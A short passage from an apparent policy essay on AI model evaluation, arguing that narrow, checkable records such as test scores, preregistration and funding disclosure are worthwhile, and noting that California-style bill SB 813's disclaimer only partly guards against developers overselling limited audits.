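The objection is strong against a certificate that declares a model safe, but much weaker against keeping records. An evaluator can report that a particular version answered 160 of 200 questions correctly under stated conditions, and others can check this without agreeing on what "safe" means. The same is true of registering a test before it starts or disclosing who paid for it. If evaluators wait to start keeping records, they also won't be able to go back and record the tests they are running now.

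Narrow statements can still mislead people, as ISO certificates do. An AI developer could advertise a limited audit as proof that its model is safe. SB 813 addresses only part of this risk. It requires the state to publish a disclaimer that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but the disclaimer will be on a government website, where few of the developer's customers are likely to see it.
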